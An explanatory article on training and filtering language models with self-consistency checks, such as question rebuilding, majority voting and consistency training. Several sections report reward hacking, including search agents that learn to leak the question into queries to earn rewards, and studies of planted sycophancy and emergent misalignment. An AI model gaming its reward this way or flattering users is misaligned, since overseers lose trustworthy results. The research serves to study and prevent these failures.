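Jin and colleagues tested six small open models on questions about medical images and found that they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. With $f$ that high, $t/f$ can't exceed about 1.4. Many verdicts barely depended on the image. When the researchers replaced it with a similar image from another case, 66% of the wrong approvals and 70% of the right ones stayed the same.

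Errors also remained when the models used their verdicts to revise their answers. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the model judged them correct. Fewer than 6% had been corrected.

When a model approves content it has just made, this shows that it applied the same standard in writing and judging. That consistency is useful in a system that revises its own work, because a model whose standard shifts between steps may undo good work or stop enforcing a rule. But a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital can consistently give that answer and approve it. To test whether the standard is right, the check needs evidence from outside the model, such as an image, a document or the result of running a program.

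Jin and colleagues tried to make the verdict depend on the image again. For example, the model may have approved an answer that puts a shadow in the left lung, while a fresh attempt puts it in the right lung. A new prompt then shows the image and asks only which side the shadow is on, without mentioning either answer, and a fixed rule turns the observation into a verdict. This method withdrew 24% of the wrong approvals and 12% of the right ones, so the odds that a remaining approval is correct rise by a factor of only about 1.16. The gain is small because the same model still has to read the image.

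## Training a model on whether its question can be rebuilt

The checks described so far sort outputs that a model has already produced. A developer can also train the model by rewarding outputs that pass. This is attractive when nobody has the correct answers, because the original question is always available to compare with the rebuilt one. But training also changes how strongly a pass indicates that an answer is correct.

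In the earlier example of 100 answers, the check passed 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones. A model that learned to give only answers like these would be right 92% of the time instead of 80%. A second round would add nothing, because all the remaining wrong answers would pass the check, making $f$ equal to 1. Reinforcement learning can make the model worse, because the model tries new outputs and repeats whatever scores well. If copying the question into the answer earns a high score, the model will learn to copy. Allamanis and colleagues expected this kind of leakage if anyone trained a model on round-trip correctness for code.

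### Cycle-Consistent Search

An and colleagues at Meta and UCLA train search agents, which query a search engine, read the results and write an answer. In one of their examples, the agent must find the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. A good run finds the architect (Adrian Smith), then his birthplace (Chicago), then its population. One bad run stops after finding the birthplace, and another finds the birthplace of the building's chief structural engineer instead (Fulton, Missouri).

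Their method, Cycle-Consistent Search, gives each run a reward as follows:

1. The agent searches, reading up to ten results per query, and writes its answer.
2. A program deletes the answer, which often restates the question.
3. A small model replaces each name in the queries with a tag for its type. "Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa?" now mentions only a location. The search results keep their names.
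4. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the masked queries and the results, and writes the question that seems to lie behind them. If the results don't support one definite question, it has to write "N/A".
5. The reward is the embedding similarity between the original question and the rebuilt one.

The agent makes five attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The objective is to make the rebuilt question as close as possible to the original, on average:

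$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(e(q),\, e(\hat{q})\big)\big], \qquad \hat{q} = G(\psi(\tau))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters, $q$ for the question, $\tau$ for the full record of the search, $\psi$ for the deletion and masking, $G$ for the rebuilding model, which stays fixed, and $e$ for the embedding.

An and colleagues justify this by describing a good search as a lossless encoding of the question. But the question is also a lossless encoding of itself, so without $\psi$ an agent could get a nearly perfect reward by repeating the question as its first query. The reward also doesn't depend on the answer, so an agent that finds the right population but writes down the wrong number gets the same reward as one that writes down the right one. The method therefore works only if better searches tend to produce better answers.

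They apparently do. The table shows average accuracy on seven question sets. The third column is Search-R1, which rewards answers that match an answer key, and the fourth is a model that grades each search against written criteria.

| Model | Best untrained method | Answer key | Model judge | Rebuilt question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.486 | 0.601 | 0.580 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.461 | 0.649 | 0.579 | 0.636 |
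| Qwen3-32B | 0.607 | 0.649 | 0.624 | 0.662 |

The best untrained method was a prompted search agent for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, and a single search before answering for Qwen3-4B.

Training on whether the question could be rebuilt therefore worked about as well as training with an answer key. The differences are too small to support a stronger claim. With Qwen2.5-7B, the agent's whole lead comes from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions on which it got five more right. Search-R1 was also at a disadvantage, because its reward required an exact match while the final test accepted correct answers in any wording.

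The lead over the model judge is clear for the two smaller models but doubtful for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B agent trained with the judge scored only 0.556 on TriviaQA, while an untrained agent scored 0.881. Without that odd result, the judge-trained agent would lead by 0.636 to 0.623.

An and colleagues also tested two of the models on open-ended research reports, which Gemini 2.5 Pro graded. Cycle-Consistent Search scored 14% higher than Search-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B and 20% higher with Qwen3-4B. With Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 did worse than an untrained agent, so training on short factual answers may not suit long reports.

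### How masking reveals leakage

To test for leakage, An and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B four times and changed only what the rebuilding model could see.

| Visible to the rebuilding model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries, results and final answer | 0.561 |
| Queries and results | 0.545 |
| Results only | 0.584 |
| Masked queries and results | 0.606 |

The agent's accuracy fell from 0.584 to 0.545 when the rebuilding model was given the queries along with the results, even though the extra information should make the question easier to recover. The agent was evidently earning rewards for something other than good searching. Masking the names in the queries raised accuracy to 0.606, so the copied names were the problem. The rest of each query is useful because it shows what the agent was looking for.

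Leakage lowered accuracy most on questions that need several searches. On the four sets of such questions, accuracy averaged 0.422 after training with unmasked queries and 0.503 with masked ones. An untrained agent averaged 0.425, so training with the leaky reward did not improve accuracy on these questions. This is consistent with the agent learning to put the whole question into a query instead of splitting it into steps.

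The evidence for deleting the final answer is weaker. With unmasked queries, deleting it lowered accuracy from 0.561 to 0.545. An and colleagues didn't test masked queries with the answer left in.

Masking also doesn't fully prevent the agent from leaking the question through its search query. In one of the paper's examples, the agent searches for the entire question, "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji?" Masking removes only "Wenji", so the profession and birth year remain, and search results often repeat the missing name. The main protection is then the instruction that Gemini write "N/A" when the evidence is insufficient. This seems to have worked here, as the results described Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937, and the reward was low. But an agent in training will keep finding queries where the protection depends on Gemini following that instruction.

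### Rebuilding as a filter on training data

A developer can also use the check before training, to choose which answers the model learns from. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took questions in mathematics, science and programming, and discarded the supplied answers. A Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each question and put each solution through three filters:

1. The model reads the solution, infers the question, and judges whether it matches the original.
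2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the solution is complete and correct.

Each filter ran five times, and a solution had to pass every time. The model then trained on the first accepted solution to each question. Qwen3-4B rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another mathematics competition, an average gain of 8.4 points. Applying the filters to every new problem gave similar scores, 68.0% and 45.3%, but needed up to 168 model calls per problem instead of one.

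Filtering mattered most for programming. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered accuracy on two test sets by 2.1 and 1.1 points, while training on filtered ones raised it by 3.9 and 4.4. In mathematics, even unfiltered solutions gave an average gain of 2.4 points.

Lee and Liang never removed the question-rebuilding filter alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from it. When they replaced all three filters with one short question about correctness, also asked five times, the gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. The 3.5-point difference could come from the rebuilding, the search for errors, or the much stricter wording of the third filter, and part of it could be luck. With three repetitions instead of five, the full set of filters gave a gain of only 4.1 points, less than the short question did with five. Training on every accepted solution, instead of only the first,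 also reduced the gain to 4.9 points.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Nie, Liu and colleagues developed the filters to screen answers to unsolved questions, and tested them on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set with an answer key. About 13% of the answers were right. The table shows results with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, with $f$ calculated from the published percentages.

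| Filter | $t$ | $f$ | $t/f$ | Right among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 22% |
| Rebuilding, errors, correctness | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 24% |
| Correctness, reconsidered five times | 0.43 | 0.16 | 2.7 | 29% |
| All three, each repeated three times | 0.34 | 0.11 | 3.0 | 31% |

Rebuilding and the search for errors together added two percentage points. Reconsidering the verdict on correctness added seven, without any rebuilding.

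Rebuilding the question probably adds little because neither team hides the wording that an answer copies from it. A solution that restates the problem and then makes an arithmetic mistake still leads back to the right question. The filter should mainly catch off-topic answers, which capable models rarely write. On real unsolved questions, 144 answers passed all the filters. Reviewers could check 91 of them and accepted 10. Many of the rejected answers cited works that don't exist.

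### Rebuilding only the hidden part

Arithmetic answers usually contain too little information to recover the whole question. She, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *DuPO*, avoid this by splitting the input into a known part $x_k$ and an unknown part $x_u$. The second generation receives the known part along with the output, and has to recover only the rest:

$$\hat{x}_u = G(y,\, x_k)$$

The reward increases as $\hat{x}_u$ gets closer to $x_u$. This turns the hidden-number check from the arithmetic section into a reward. In the shirt problem, the model would have to recover the sale price from its own answer and the discount.

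Shuaijie She and colleagues report that the training raised scores on four mathematics benchmarks by an average of 6.4 points. It also raised translation quality across 756 translation directions by 2.1 points on COMET, a measure trained on human ratings. Using the check to choose between finished answers, without training, improved results by 9.3 points.

One model can perform both tasks, so it may make the same error in both. If it misreads the discount the same way in both directions, it still recovers the sale price, and its wrong answer receives the full reward. A single use of the check would accept only that one wrong answer, but training on the reward makes the model more likely to repeat the misreading.

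### The consensus trap

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured in *CoVerRL* how this kind of reinforcement develops when the reward comes from majority voting. They studied test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question 64 times. Training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every sample that matches it.

Rewarding the most common answer works well at first, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose all 64 answers to a hard question are wrong, and the most common one appears ten times. Training mistakenly rewards those ten but correctly gives nothing to the other 54, so 84% of the rewards are right. As training continues, the model's answers become more alike. Once the same wrong answer appears 60 times, only 4 of the 64 rewards are right. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap.

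With Qwen3-1.7B, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% during training, while the majority answer stayed right about 70% of the time. The model's average score on four benchmarks still rose from 27.4% to 33.1%, so the trap limited progress but didn't reverse it. Discarding questions with weak majorities helped only briefly, because such questions disappeared as the answers converged.

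The proposed remedy, CoVerRL, also trains the model to check solutions, using the majority answer as an example of a right answer and the rarest answer as an example of a wrong one. Training uses a question only if the model approves most of the majority solutions it checks. This check rejected about 22% of wrong solutions at the start and nearly 50% later. It rejected about 5% of right solutions throughout. In the notation used here, $t$ stayed at about 0.95 and $f$ fell from 0.78 to 0.50. Across three models, first-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with majority voting alone.

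A checker can learn to reject majority errors even though its training examples treat the majority answer as correct. This is probably because most majorities are right, so the checker learns what sound reasoning usually looks like and can apply that to the exceptions. Training is sensitive to the balance of right and wrong examples. In a related method that did not use equal numbers of each, the checker learned to reject everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

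A reward based on the original question avoids part of this problem, because the question doesn't change as the model's answers converge. In tests by An and colleagues, Cycle-Consistent Search scored 6 to 9 points higher than training on majority votes.

### Whether to train for consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency much more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, and some faults are invisible in a single answer. Their main example is sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion. Each reply may look reasonable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares replies to users with different opinions. They propose adding a term for such comparisons:

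$$\max_\theta\; \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big]\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures success at ordinary training, $\phi$ is 0 if the two answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

They argue that this would make better use of limited training data, since $\phi$ often needs no correct answers. They also argue that judging whether two answers conflict is easier than writing consistent ones. They would also train models to behave as they say they would, so that a model that says it would refuse a request does refuse it. This would make the model's behaviour easier to audit.

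Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming vague, which is why they keep $\mathcal{L}$. They also discuss a more serious worry, that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself and recognise when someone is testing it. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately should be easier to oversee.

But $\mathcal{L}$ can correct a consistent mistake only if the ordinary training covers it. On a question without a known answer, two identical wrong answers get the same $\phi$ as two right ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig raise a similar concern with their consistency dilemma, although their evidence was weak.

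The strongest reply comes from an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave, producing 108 faulty models, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two of these train a model to respond as if the user had not stated an opinion, which is close to what Pres and colleagues recommend for sycophancy.

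The best methods reduced reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. They reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more broadly, in about 75%. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs. The sycophantic models would agree, for example, that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

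Africa and Mani also prove when choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs makes a fault more common. Let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If $\eta$ rises with the score, selection makes the fault more common, and choosing from more candidates makes it more common still. If $\eta$ falls, selection makes the fault less common. Suppose 20% of outputs are faulty. If faulty outputs always score higher than sound ones, the highest-scoring of three outputs is faulty 49% of the time ($1 - 0.8^3$). If they always score lower, it is faulty less than 1% of the time ($0.2^3$). For a check that only passes or fails answers, $\eta$ falls exactly when $t > f$.

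In their experiments, however, selection explained only part of the change. Training on the model's own outputs without any selection accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults. Selection and self-revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

This doesn't refute Pres and colleagues, who want consistency training used alongside ordinary training. Africa and Mani applied it alone, to models with deliberately planted faults, and none of the seven methods rebuilds a question. But the results show that developers can't assume consistency training is harmless. Developers can measure $\eta$ by labeling a sample of outputs and checking whether the high-scoring ones are more often wrong. They would need to repeat this during training, because a model that learns to copy its question can get high scores with outputs that were rare when training began.
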